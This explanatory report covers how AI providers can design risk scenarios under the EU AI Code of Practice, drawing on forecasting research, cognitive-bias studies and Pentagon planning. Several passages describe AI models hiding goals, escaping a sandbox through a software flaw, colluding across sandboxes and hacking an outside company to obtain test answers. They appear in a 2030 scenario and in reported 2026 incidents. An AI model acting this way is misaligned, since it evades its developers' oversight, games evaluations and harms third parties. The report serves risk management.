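### Where the Code needs each kind

Providers most clearly need to explore possible futures when they identify systemic risks. Under recital (g), they should extrapolate from current adoption rates and research trends at this stage. Measure 2.1 also has them compile risks that "could" stem from the model, using information from outside the company. Measure 3.1 lists methods for gathering this information, including trend forecasts, expert panels and community consultations. A provider that only reused last year's scenarios would have little use for such forecasts or outside information.

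Providers must also review their safety framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market. In the review, they must consider how they expect to develop their models, and how people will use them, over the following 12 months. This is a short horizon for futures research, but it still requires some imagination.

Evaluation and the release decision need fixed cases. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to compare test scores across versions of the model, and Measure 4.1 requires risk tiers to be measurable. If a provider changed the hospital scenario before each test, it could not tell whether a higher score came from a more capable model or an easier network. The comparison with a "safe reference model" in Appendix 2.2 would have the same problem.

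Older industries also combine the two approaches. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five set firm requirements for unacceptable events and also estimate probabilities across a wider range of events. A nuclear plant, for example, might have to survive one specified accident whatever its probability, while engineers also estimate the risk from many others. The researchers want AI to follow this pattern but warn that firm guarantees are difficult for models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

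### What can a provider learn from public scenarios?

Governments have published exploratory scenarios about AI that any provider can use. One of the most recent sets is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five possible worlds in 2030 and replaces a set from 2023.

Officials and more than 70 experts built the 2023 set by choosing five major uncertainties and defining two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. The 2026 set has six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty.

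Two of the scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", are especially useful for a provider whose risk tiers depend on capability. AI capability scores 1 in both, but security scores 4 in "Slow Burn" and 2 in "Open Frontier". The difference comes largely from access. In "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

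A provider could place the hospital attack in that world. Its own model's refusals would offer less protection because the criminals could download a similar model, and many more groups might be capable of the attack. The provider might also be tempted to relax its safeguards, arguing that competitors had released something just as dangerous. Some safety frameworks already contain "marginal-risk" clauses for this situation. According to CADE Project, the AI Office stressed at a July 2026 meeting with signatories that providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

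In the "Take-Off" scenario, a highly capable system has developed its own goals, hides them and controls critical infrastructure, while people approve recommendations they barely understand. A provider could use this scenario to look for safeguards that are documented but don't work in practice, such as a human approval step that nobody has time to perform properly.

The Government Office for Science scenarios can't replace the ones Measure 2.2 requires. They contain almost none of the attackers, budgets and causal steps an evaluator needs, and they don't specify what a model must do to pass. They also describe 2030, while a provider may be deciding whether to release a model next month. The Office intended the set to be broad and encourages users to develop narrower stress tests from it.

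A provider also cannot use the five scenarios to calculate an average risk. That would require a complete list of futures that do not overlap, with a probability for each. The scenarios have no probabilities, and the real future could combine elements of several. They assume no new intervention by the UK government, so that officials can test policies against them. A provider that copied this assumption could overstate the danger if new rules were likely.

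Public sets also age quickly. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, presents four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios use information up to October 2025. Both the paper and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which included the scenarios, considered all four plausible. In the slowest, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. The British set, published only four months after the OECD's, has no such scenario, since even its minimum capability score corresponds to systems "substantially more capable" than those of mid-2026.

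### Forecasts and the signatories' joint exercise

Forecasts can be scored against events in a way that scenarios cannot. A common method is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it doesn't. One result proves little, but a long record can show whether a forecaster is reliable. Such records have some importance under the Code, because a provider's safety margin must take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

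Measure 1.1 requires a provider to forecast when it will pass its next risk tier. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The provider may also take into account aggregate forecasts, which combine estimates from several providers. If five companies expected a capability in 4, 6, 9, 12 and 30 months, the median would be 9 months, while the average would be about 12 because the 30-month estimate raises it.

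Signatories discussed an aggregate forecasting exercise with the Forecasting Research Institute at a taskforce meeting on 27 March 2026. The institute organises panels of experts and skilled forecasters. It also makes conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an event if a government adopts a certain policy. These could connect forecasts to scenarios, for example by estimating how many hospital attacks would succeed if "Open Frontier" came true.

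The outcome of the exercise is unclear, and no results appear to be public as of early December 2026. CADE Project's summary of the next meeting, on 17 July, does not mention forecasts. Neither does CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, though it reports that the meeting ended with an update on ongoing initiatives, which could have included the exercise.

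A joint forecast is also difficult in practice because providers define their own risk tiers. If each provider estimates when it will pass its next tier, the estimates refer to different events, and their median means very little. Providers would need a shared question, such as when a model will first complete a full attack on a particular simulated hospital network. A common planning scenario could supply that question.

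### Should every provider plan against the same cases?

The AI Office could write a few planning scenarios for all providers, or the signatories could agree on them. The taskforce would be a natural place to do this, since the European Commission says the taskforce is meant to help signatories apply the Code coherently.

Comparability is the strongest argument for common cases. GovAI recommends that providers report in a standardised format how much their models help with biological misuse, and that they link capability thresholds to named responses. These measures would help most if providers also assumed similar attackers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* argues for more standardised tiers that would be easier to compare and combine but still leave room for innovation. Tiers that refer to the same planning scenario would be a step in that direction.

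Common cases would also make self-serving choices harder. A provider that writes the scenario, runs the test and decides what counts as a pass can make its model look safer at any of these three stages, perhaps without meaning to. Martino Lena complains that the AI Office has to enforce the rules against definitions it has little power over. A common scenario would give the office control over at least one of the three stages.

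The most familiar objection is that providers might "teach to the test". A provider could train its model to refuse the exact requests in the hospital scenario but not requests for help with a similar attack on a pharmacy chain. The AI Office could reduce this problem by publishing the scenario but keeping the test tasks secret and changing them regularly. Armed forces have long used common planning scenarios and have seen how they can go wrong.

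Shared blind spots are more serious, because secrecy would not fix them. If each provider writes its own scenarios, one may notice a danger the others missed, whereas providers using a single list could all miss it. For example, METR's template has no scenarios for harmful manipulation, so if every provider had treated it as the official list, none would have had a scenario for that risk.

A common scenario may also suit some models badly, because the available safeguards depend on how people access a model. The common version could therefore specify the harm and the attacker's skills and budget, and let each provider describe access and safeguards.

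Touzet and colleagues sketch an alternative in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This would preserve more variety than a common list. But an auditor who sees only one company's work may not notice that it assumes weaker attackers than other companies do.

A common core of cases would keep most of the benefits. The AI Office might write two cases for each of the four specified risks and expect providers to add their own. It may be able to start without revising the Code, because Measure 2.1 already requires signatories to take relevant information from the AI Office into account when they identify risks. If the office sent them the cases as information, signatories would have to consider them but would not have to adopt them. Making the cases compulsory would require a stronger legal basis.

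### From exploration to a planning set

A provider can combine the two kinds of scenario by first exploring many possible futures, then selecting a few as fixed cases for its tests.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company that already does something like this. The company assesses known risks and also holds periodic workshops to look for new ones, with outside experts where relevant. If a workshop identifies a new threat scenario, the company designs new assessments for it where relevant.

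Suppose a provider's workshops produce 30 scenarios for cyber offence. The provider could sort them into perhaps eight groups, each needing the same tests and safeguards, and choose the most demanding plausible scenario from each group. It would keep the other 22 on a reserve list, recording why each was left out and what evidence would justify reinstating it.

Selection is the weakest step in this design because it can discard the unfamiliar scenarios that exploration produced. Murray and colleagues argue that risk models must represent enough of the possible risks to support a decision on whether to release an AI model. They prefer attacks with historical precedents, which keeps the set realistic but on its own would favour familiar attacks over new ones. They compensate by including some novel elements, looking for attacks that were impossible before AI, and checking their choices with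 cybersecurity experts. A provider could go further and reserve one or two places for scenarios with no precedent.

A provider could also drop an awkward scenario between the two stages, so outside reviewers should see the full list of 30 as well as the final eight.

The set then needs regular revision. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, the chairs of the groups that drafted the Code recommended reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Two years may be reasonable for a legal text but is too long for a planning set. The Government Office for Science reports that the length of software tasks leading models could complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a human, grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, an increase of about 180-fold in less than two years. An attack that looked far too ambitious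 for a model at the start of that period could be an easy test by the end.

A yearly revision would fit the existing review of the safety framework, and a serious incident could trigger an earlier one. But every revision makes results harder to compare with earlier ones. The provider can reduce this problem by testing one model on both the old and the new set. Suppose its current model completes 40% of the tasks in the old set and 25% in the harder new one, and the next model completes 35% of the new set. Comparing 40% with 35% would suggest that the next model is less capable, but it scores ten percentage points higher than the current model on the new set.

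Some cases will eventually become so easy that every model passes the test, which then no longer distinguishes between models. The provider can replace the test, but it should keep the scenario and its safeguards, because any of those models may now be able to help carry out the attack.

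## When does added detail make a set of scenarios worse?

Added detail makes a set of scenarios worse when it changes nothing that the provider will test, estimate or protect against. Each extra detail makes a scenario less probable, yet readers often find the longer version more convincing. Adding detail also takes time the provider could spend on a danger missing from the set. Evaluators still need some detail to build a test, so the provider has to choose which details to keep.

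### Six likely details make an unlikely story

A detailed scenario comes true only if every part of it does. Suppose a scenario has six details, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have come true. The chance of the whole is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

If a scenario has six independent details, each 80% likely, every detail seems safe to assume, but the chance that all six are true is only 26%. With ten such details, the chance falls to 11%.

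A broad detail lowers a scenario's probability less than a narrow one does. "At least 20 hospitals" includes an attack on 40, while "exactly 40 hospitals" excludes almost every possible attack. An evaluator can work with either, so ranges are usually better.

Unnecessary details can also distort a risk estimate. In the invented hospital attack, the model's help gave the criminals a 3% chance of success. Suppose the scenario also specifies that the attack happens in winter and begins with a fraudulent email. If half of successful attacks happen in winter, and 60% of those begin with such an email, the chance of this exact attack is 0.9%. A provider that reported 0.9% as the risk of hospital attacks would understate that risk by 70%. In a set of triplets like Kaplan and Garrick's, each scenario has to represent a group of similar events.

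### Why the longer story can seem more likely

People who judge scenarios by intuition tend to rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. Whenever both events happen, each one happens, so the pair cannot be more probable than either event alone.

In their best-known test of scenarios, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The second group's average estimate was more than three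 times as high. The researchers found the same pattern in estimates about oil prices, and among 245 students who judged the risk of a flood.

| Participants | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Break in US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and a break in relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and a 30% fall in consumption: 0.36% |
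| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Earthquake in California that causes such a flood: 3.1% |

The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

A causal link between the details seems to account for much of this error. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the share fell to 29%.

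Adding a motive can also make a misuse scenario seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked four possible findings by likelihood. On average, students whose list said he "killed one of his employees" ranked the killing as less likely than students whose list added "to prevent him from talking to the police". According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive raises apparent likelihood most when it is plausible but not obvious. A scenario writer who thinks of a clever motive for a criminal group may therefore make the attack seem more likely without having learned anything about real criminals.

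### How far do these results apply?

Each forecaster in the Poland experiment saw only one version of the question, so, as the forum post *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, nobody could have read the shorter version as "a break in relations without an invasion". But it also means that no forecaster contradicted themselves. Those who read about the invasion may have learned of a route to a break that the others had overlooked, and sensibly raised their estimates. If so, the estimates for the shorter question were too low, and the scenario was useful.

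That explanation doesn't work for the heart attack question, where the same people compared both statements, but it does show why the results are not an argument against scenarios. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible. They objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* reviews the dispute. In 2001, Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published joint experiments on the question, about which Hertwig and Kahneman had disagreed, and found that frequencies did not always remove the error. Using frequencies is still an easy precaution. A provider could ask its experts how many of 1,000 attacks on hospitals would succeed,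 and then how many of the successful ones would begin with a fraudulent email. Few experts would give a larger number for the second question.

Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then judged the result it had imagined to be more likely than the other group did. But if an event is hard to picture, trying to imagine it can make it seem less likely. In a 1985 study by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students imagined catching an invented disease. This made catching it seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, and less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

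A scenario workshop could therefore lead the provider to rank a dramatic blackout too high and a dull failure in accounting software too low. The provider could limit this by asking people who did not write the scenarios to estimate the probabilities, and by showing them a short version of each scenario first.

### What readers miss when a branch is missing

Too much detail on a few scenarios can also make the set look complete. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the experiment.

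The full tree showed six groups of reasons why a car might fail to start, such as a weak battery or a fuel problem, plus "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each. Some participants saw a version without three of the six groups. They should have counted all the failures from the missing groups under "all other problems", but they counted only a small part of them there.

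| Participants who saw a shortened tree | Share they gave to "other" | Share implied by the full tree |
|---|---|---|
| 29 ordinary participants, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 ordinary participants, without battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 car mechanics, without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, did somewhat better than the first group but still missed about half of what "other" should have contained. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. If AI risk works the same way, a missing scenario may hide one source of risk and also lower a provider's estimate of the total.

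Forgetting may be only one reason the participants neglected the missing causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. People might fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which category a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree had included the important ones (credibility). All three could affect a scenario list. Credibility is a particular concern because a reviewer has good reason to trust a polished document from a provider's best experts.

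These results suggest that an "other" category is worth having but achieves little by itself, since every participant had one. A provider can make it more useful by estimating its size from past incidents. If 3 of the last 12 serious incidents in the industry matched none of the provider's scenarios, "other" should probably account for much more than 5% of the risk. Slovic and colleagues note that engineers rarely calculated the chance that a new dam would fail, although about 1 in 300 failed while the reservoir was first filling.

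The provider can then search the category with specific questions. Slovic and colleagues list things that experts tend to overlook, including human error, failures that disable several safeguards at once, and the way people respond to protection. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. Levees can increase average yearly flood damage because they encourage people to build behind them. A provider could ask whether hospitals might neglect their offline backups because they trust the model's refusals.

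### How much ground do five scenarios cover?

Suppose five variables matter for cyber offence: the attacker, the target, access to the model, the tools around it and the safeguards. If each has three possible values, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Five scenarios cover about 2% of them, and adding a page of detail to each does not change that figure.

The figure exaggerates the problem because it gives every combination equal weight. Some combinations are impossible, many need the same tests, and one common attack may account for more risk than a hundred unusual ones. The figure is still a useful warning to a provider that describes its five scenarios as comprehensive.

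Morphological analysis is a systematic way to search such a space. The astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s, partly to look for new designs of jet engine. A provider could apply it as follows:

1. List the variables that could change a test, safeguard or estimate.
2. Give each variable a few values, including some that seem unlikely.
3. Compare the values in pairs and remove any pair that cannot occur together.
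4. Group the remaining combinations that need the same tests and safeguards.
5. Write scenarios for groups that differ widely from each other.

The third step saves the most work. With five variables of three values each, there are only 90 pairs of values to check. Each impossible pair, such as an attacker having no money and a private data centre, rules out 27 of the 243 combinations.

Covering every pair of values is also a more achievable target. Software testers often choose their tests so that every pair appears in at least one test. In this example, 11 well-chosen scenarios are enough to cover all 90 pairs. Five scenarios can cover at most 50.

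Appendix 1.3 of the Code is a good source of variables, but a provider cannot simply combine all 37 of its sources of risk. Even if each were only present or absent, there would be more than 137 billion combinations. Some defence planners use computers to search large numbers of scenarios, but somebody still has to choose the variables, and morphological analysis cannot find a danger that depends on a variable nobody listed.

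### Failures of imagination, or failures to act?

After a disaster, critics often blame a "failure of imagination". The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001, did much to popularise the phrase. Its 2004 report concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination", because leaders had not understood how serious the threat was.

People had imagined something very similar before the September 11 attacks, and the 9/11 Commission's report describes several examples. In 1995, a plotter arrested in the Philippines told investigators of an idea to crash a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. In 1999, US aviation security analysts wrote a paper with several hijacking scenarios, including a suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because they wrongly assumed that hijackers would want to bargain for the release of prisoners.

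The 9/11 Commission described a broader failure than a lack of ideas. It criticised intelligence analysts for not studying how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon and for not working out which warning signs to look for. It wanted government to make the exercise of imagination routine, even bureaucratic. It also found failures of policy, capabilities and management, so it did not claim that better scenarios alone would have prevented the attacks.

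Such failures look simpler in hindsight than they were, because officials had also imagined many attacks that never happened and could not prepare for all of them. Britain's pandemic preparations, which concentrated on influenza before COVID-19, are hard to judge for the same reason. It is fairer to ask whether anyone was responsible for an imagined danger, knew its warning signs and had to respond when they appeared.

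### Did published scenarios anticipate the Hugging Face attack?

An incident from July 2026 provides a test. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it used only internally. According to its technical report, OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to see what the models could do, and kept the models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program for storing and distributing software, and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

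*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarises an investigation by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into AI agents that were trying to cheat on a test. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes worked together through a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack to obtain the answers.

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw this as the first real case of a loss-of-control scenario that had long worried researchers. The Code, then a year old, already contained most of the elements of that scenario.

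| Part of the incident | Closest match in the Code |
|---|---|
| Models act against their developer's wishes | Loss of control, one of the specified systemic risks (Appendix 1.4) |
| They break out of a sandbox | Sandboxes as protection against a model copying itself out of the company (Appendix 4.4) |
| Agents in separate sandboxes cooperate | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems (Appendix 1.3.2) |
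| They exploit a weakness in the developer's own network | Lack of appropriate infrastructure security (Appendix 1.3.3) |
| They attack another company to get test answers | Only general terms, such as "lawlessness" (Appendix 1.3.2) |

METR's template also had an example in which an AI system takes over computing power without permission, so the general danger was familiar, but a provider still had to work out the sequence of events.

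A two-sentence scenario could have been enough: "During a test with safeguards disabled, agents find a shared service that connects their sandboxes and use it to reach the internet. They attack an outside company that holds something they need for a higher score." This is easy to write in hindsight, but mentioning the shared service would have helped because engineers could have tested it. Naming Artifactory or Hugging Face in advance would have made the scenario much less likely to come true and hardly any more useful.

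There were also warning signs, both at other developers and at OpenAI itself. In March 2026, developers affiliated with Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without authorisation and tried to mine cryptocurrency, according to *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026). In April, an Anthropic model under test emailed the company's head of model safety to say that it was on the internet. At OpenAI, a team noticed an agent using the message board in late May, as Jackson and Ford report, and in early July agents compromised Artifactory and caused an outage. OpenAI missed several chances to recognise what was happening. As with the hijackings, a better scenario would have helped only if somebody had connected it to these signs.

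### Finding the missing scenario and acting on it

A premortem is a quick way to look for scenarios that a team has missed. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. The team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why before anyone speaks. A provider could ask its staff to imagine that, a year from now, its model has contributed to a disaster that matches none of its scenarios.

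The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. A 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain, but it did not show that the extra reasons were correct. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, students who reviewed a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it after a premortem than after other kinds of critique, which is useful only if the plan was weaker than they had thought. Imagining a disaster can also make it seem more likely, so the team should collect ideas in one session and estimate probabilities in another.

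Outside reviewers can help challenge assumptions that everyone in a company shares. The fault-tree experiment suggests that they should write their own list of dangers before they see the provider's. Appendix 3.5 of the Code generally requires independent evaluators to test the model, but no measure requires outsiders to review the scenarios. The AI Office could challenge the scenarios, though its capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how few people work in the unit that exercises the new powers.

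The open-ended testing in Measure 3.2 is better at finding unexpected model behaviour than at finding a new kind of attacker or a weakness that many hospitals share, because those aren't properties of the model. The testing also carries risks, as OpenAI's evaluation shows, so a provider needs a scenario for what could go wrong during the test.

Near misses provide evidence that no one has to imagine. The Code's glossary defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Providers have to consider near misses in their own assessments, but the Code includes no separate duty to report them. Measure 9.2 mentions them only as an example of patterns that a provider might include in a serious incident report, and only if the provider detected them while monitoring a model on the market. The early signs at OpenAI came from internal testing, so a similar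 pattern might never reach the AI Office unless a serious incident followed.

According to Recital (j), it is important to record such signs early because the information is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company realises that an incident has occurred. A provider could keep a log of unexpected behaviour and check each entry against its scenarios. If an entry matches one, the person responsible for that scenario should respond. If it matches none, the provider may need a new scenario. Staff also have to feel able to raise concerns, and Measure 8.3 lists openly challenging risk decisions as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

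### When to add a detail, and when to add a scenario

For any fact that a writer wants to include, the provider can ask what would happen if the fact were different:

- **Nothing would change:** leave the fact out. The name of the hospitals' supplier is an example.
- **A test, safeguard or estimate would change, and one value covers the other plausible cases:** add it as a detail, preferably as a range. A budget of "up to €100,000" also covers groups with less money.
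- **A test, safeguard or estimate would change, and no single value covers the plausible cases:** write another scenario. Criminals who use the public version and a state that has stolen the model need different safeguards, so one scenario cannot represent both.

If time is short, the provider should write a two-sentence version of every scenario that passes this test before writing a full page on any of them.

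## What do defence planning scenarios and wargames offer as a model?

The most useful habit a provider can borrow from defence planning is to state its assumptions and then vary them. The US Department of Defense has used shared planning scenarios since 2002. Auditors found that the scenarios became too detailed to keep up to date, and that the armed services rarely questioned them. Newer methods test a plan against hundreds or thousands of cases, and wargames add a thinking opponent. But AI providers have no single known enemy, and they write their scenarios for a regulator as well as for themselves.

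### How the Pentagon writes its scenarios

A defence planning scenario describes a possible war some years ahead, so officials can work out which forces they would need. In the 1990s the US Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each used its own assumptions, which tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had no objective way to decide whether the country needed more ships or more fighter aircraft.

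In 2002 the Pentagon therefore set up a shared process, later called Support for Strategic Analysis. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how three offices were meant to prepare each case:

1. The policy office writes the scenario itself, including the threat, the enemy's capabilities, the US objectives and the main assumptions.
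2. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, describes how US forces would fight and lists the major units, such as ships and fighter squadrons.
3. The office for cost and programme analysis works out the numbers and types of units in detail.

The services then use the result as a starting point for their own analyses, which support their budget requests.

In the best-known planning scenario of the 1990s, Iraq attacked its neighbours and North Korea invaded the South soon afterwards. The scenario specified the enemies, the warning time, the dates on which US forces would deploy and fight, and the size of the armies. Such details matter because a single assumption about timing can change how many fighter wings the Air Force can justify. Suppose the first war requires ten wings and the second requires eight. The country needs 18 wings if none can fight in both wars,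 but only 14 if the second war starts late enough for four wings to move from the first.

### What the auditors found

By September 2018 the Pentagon's library of scenarios was incomplete and out of date. The most detailed product was not available for any of the threats. Building and approving one had taken one to two years, and the responsible office had given up making them in 2012. The Joint Staff stopped producing its part in 2015 and retired all existing versions in March 2018. The services kept using the old material and updated it themselves, so their results were no longer comparable.

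GAO also found that the services were reluctant to test their assumptions. Officials said the services feared such analysis would put their own forces at risk, and had used their role in writing the starting points to include equipment they favoured. All four services tended to assume that their forces would be highly ready for war, although they expected to need four years or more to rebuild readiness. Tests could be useful when senior leaders ordered them. The Air Force, for example, found that it could reduce risk by buying F-35 fighters at a steady rate instead of a rising one and spending the savings on munitions.

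Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officials whose offices compete with the services for influence. The Pentagon replied that the services routinely tested assumptions for internal use, and that the process was poorly implemented rather than fundamentally flawed. It still accepted all three of GAO's recommendations.

Michael Fitzsimmons had worked on these scenarios, and his study for the U.S. Army War College, *Scenario Planning and Strategy in the Pentagon* (2019), gives reasons to think the problem was more fundamental. The offices had to agree on each scenario, so they often avoided hard choices. If the Army and the Marines both wanted a mission, the scenario might split it between them. In 2005 officials shortened the scenarios because the detail encouraged false precision and put off senior leaders. They also removed the alternative values for key variables because analysts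 had made little use of them. Some participants thought this meant giving up entirely on accounting for uncertainty.

The scenarios had little influence on a 2011 decision that they seemed well suited to inform. The Pentagon had to find about $400 billion in savings over ten years and decide which missions it could still afford. According to Fitzsimmons, many leaders trusted current war plans more than hypothetical scenarios, and the scenario sets were too complicated for meetings of a couple of dozen people.

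The Pentagon has since changed its rules. Under a 2022 memo, analysts must run at least one case from a common starting point and are expected to run others that differ from it, according to GAO's follow-up. Analysts must also offer leaders several options and highlight their key assumptions. GAO has closed all its recommendations as implemented, though the memo does not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date.

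### Planning for capabilities instead of one war

Paul Davis of RAND, the research organisation where Kahn had developed his scenarios, proposed an alternative in 2002. Under "capabilities-based planning", officials look for forces that would work in a wide range of circumstances, within a limited budget. Davis explains in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* that planners had long designed forces around one or two demanding scenarios, expecting those forces to handle everything else too. This worked reasonably well while the Soviet Union posed a threat almost everywhere, but much less well afterwards.

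In Davis's method, planners first list many possible conflicts by name, then vary the conditions within each important one. By 2002 the Pentagon had made progress on the first step but little on the second. The table applies his categories to the invented attack in which six criminals lock the records of 40 hospitals.

| What to vary | In a war | In the hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
| Political context | Alliances and warning time | Whether police already know the group |
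| Objectives and strategies | What the enemy wants and how it plans to get it | Ransom or disruption; one hospital at a time or all at once |
| Forces | Size and type of each army | Number of criminals, their budget and their AI agents |
| Effectiveness | Training and morale | Skill at using AI |
| Environment | Terrain and weather | Shared suppliers and the state of backups |
| Other model assumptions | How well weapons work in real combat | How well a model that passes tests does on a real network |
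| Measure of success | An early halt or an eventual one | Recovery in two days or in two weeks |

A single scenario can look like a worst case without being one. Davis points out that the Pentagon's scenarios assumed larger enemy armies than seemed likely, but were very optimistic about other conditions. A provider could make the same mistake by imagining a brilliant attacker but assuming its own staff would notice the attack within an hour.

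Davis concedes that planners still need concrete cases, because these motivate people and help them think creatively. But organisations start to treat an illustrative case as the definitive one. A provider can keep its planning scenarios and still vary the conditions around each.

### Finding the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making takes Davis's idea further by using computers. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) recommends it for cases where a best estimate of the future would be unreliable. Analysts start with a plan and ask in which futures it would fail. RAND's *Air Force Capability Development Planning* divides the work into framing the decision, generating cases, finding the plan's vulnerabilities, and weighing the trade-offs between options. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2016), a study of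 which munitions the US should buy, used many thousands of simulated 20-year series of campaigns as its cases.

"Scenario discovery" turns these results into something people can discuss. An algorithm searches the runs for simple conditions under which the plan usually fails, and those conditions become the scenario. Groves and Lempert (2007), in *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios*, did this for water management in California.

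A small version for the hospital attack needs only two uncertain quantities, the criminals' budget and the time the hospitals take to restore their records. Suppose every €2,500 lets the group attack one more hospital, so €100,000 is enough for 40. The damage is the number of hospitals attacked multiplied by the days each is affected. The provider's plan, which relies on refusals and the hospitals' backups, fails if the damage exceeds 250 hospital-days. The table shows the 20 runs, with failures in bold.

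| Days to restore records | €20,000 | €40,000 | €60,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
| 7 | 56 | 112 | 168 | 224 | **280** |
| 14 | 112 | 224 | **336** | **448** | **560** |
| 21 | 168 | **336** | **504** | **672** | **840** |

The usual algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box around all the runs and repeatedly cuts a thin slice from one side, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures in the box. Each cut normally removes a small fixed share of the runs, but in this tiny example the thinnest slice is a whole row or column.

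Removing the 3-day row would leave 8 failures in 15 runs, or 53%. Removing the €20,000 column would leave 8 in 16, or 50%, and cuts from the other two sides would leave lower failure rates still. The algorithm therefore removes the 3-day row first, then repeats the comparison.

| Slice removed | Runs left | Failures left | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 8 | 40% | 100% |
| 3 days | 15 | 8 | 53% | 100% |
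| 7 days | 10 | 7 | 70% | 88% |
| €20,000 | 8 | 7 | 88% | 88% |
| €40,000 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 75% |

Density is the share of runs in the box that fail, and coverage is the share of all failures that the box contains. At the last step, removing the 14-day row would also give a density of 100%, but would leave only four failures in the box, so the example keeps the larger box. The final box describes a scenario in which the criminals have at least €60,000 and the hospitals need at least two weeks to recover.

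The analyst can choose the second-to-last box instead of the last. It also includes groups with €40,000, so it covers one more failure but adds one false alarm. Neither box contains the run in which a group with €100,000 attacks hospitals that recover in a week, so the provider might need a second scenario for well-funded groups.

The density of failures depends on which values someone chose to test, so it is not a probability, though it is easy to misread as one. The plan fails in 40% of these runs, and adding a row for hospitals that recover in one day would lower that figure without making anyone safer.

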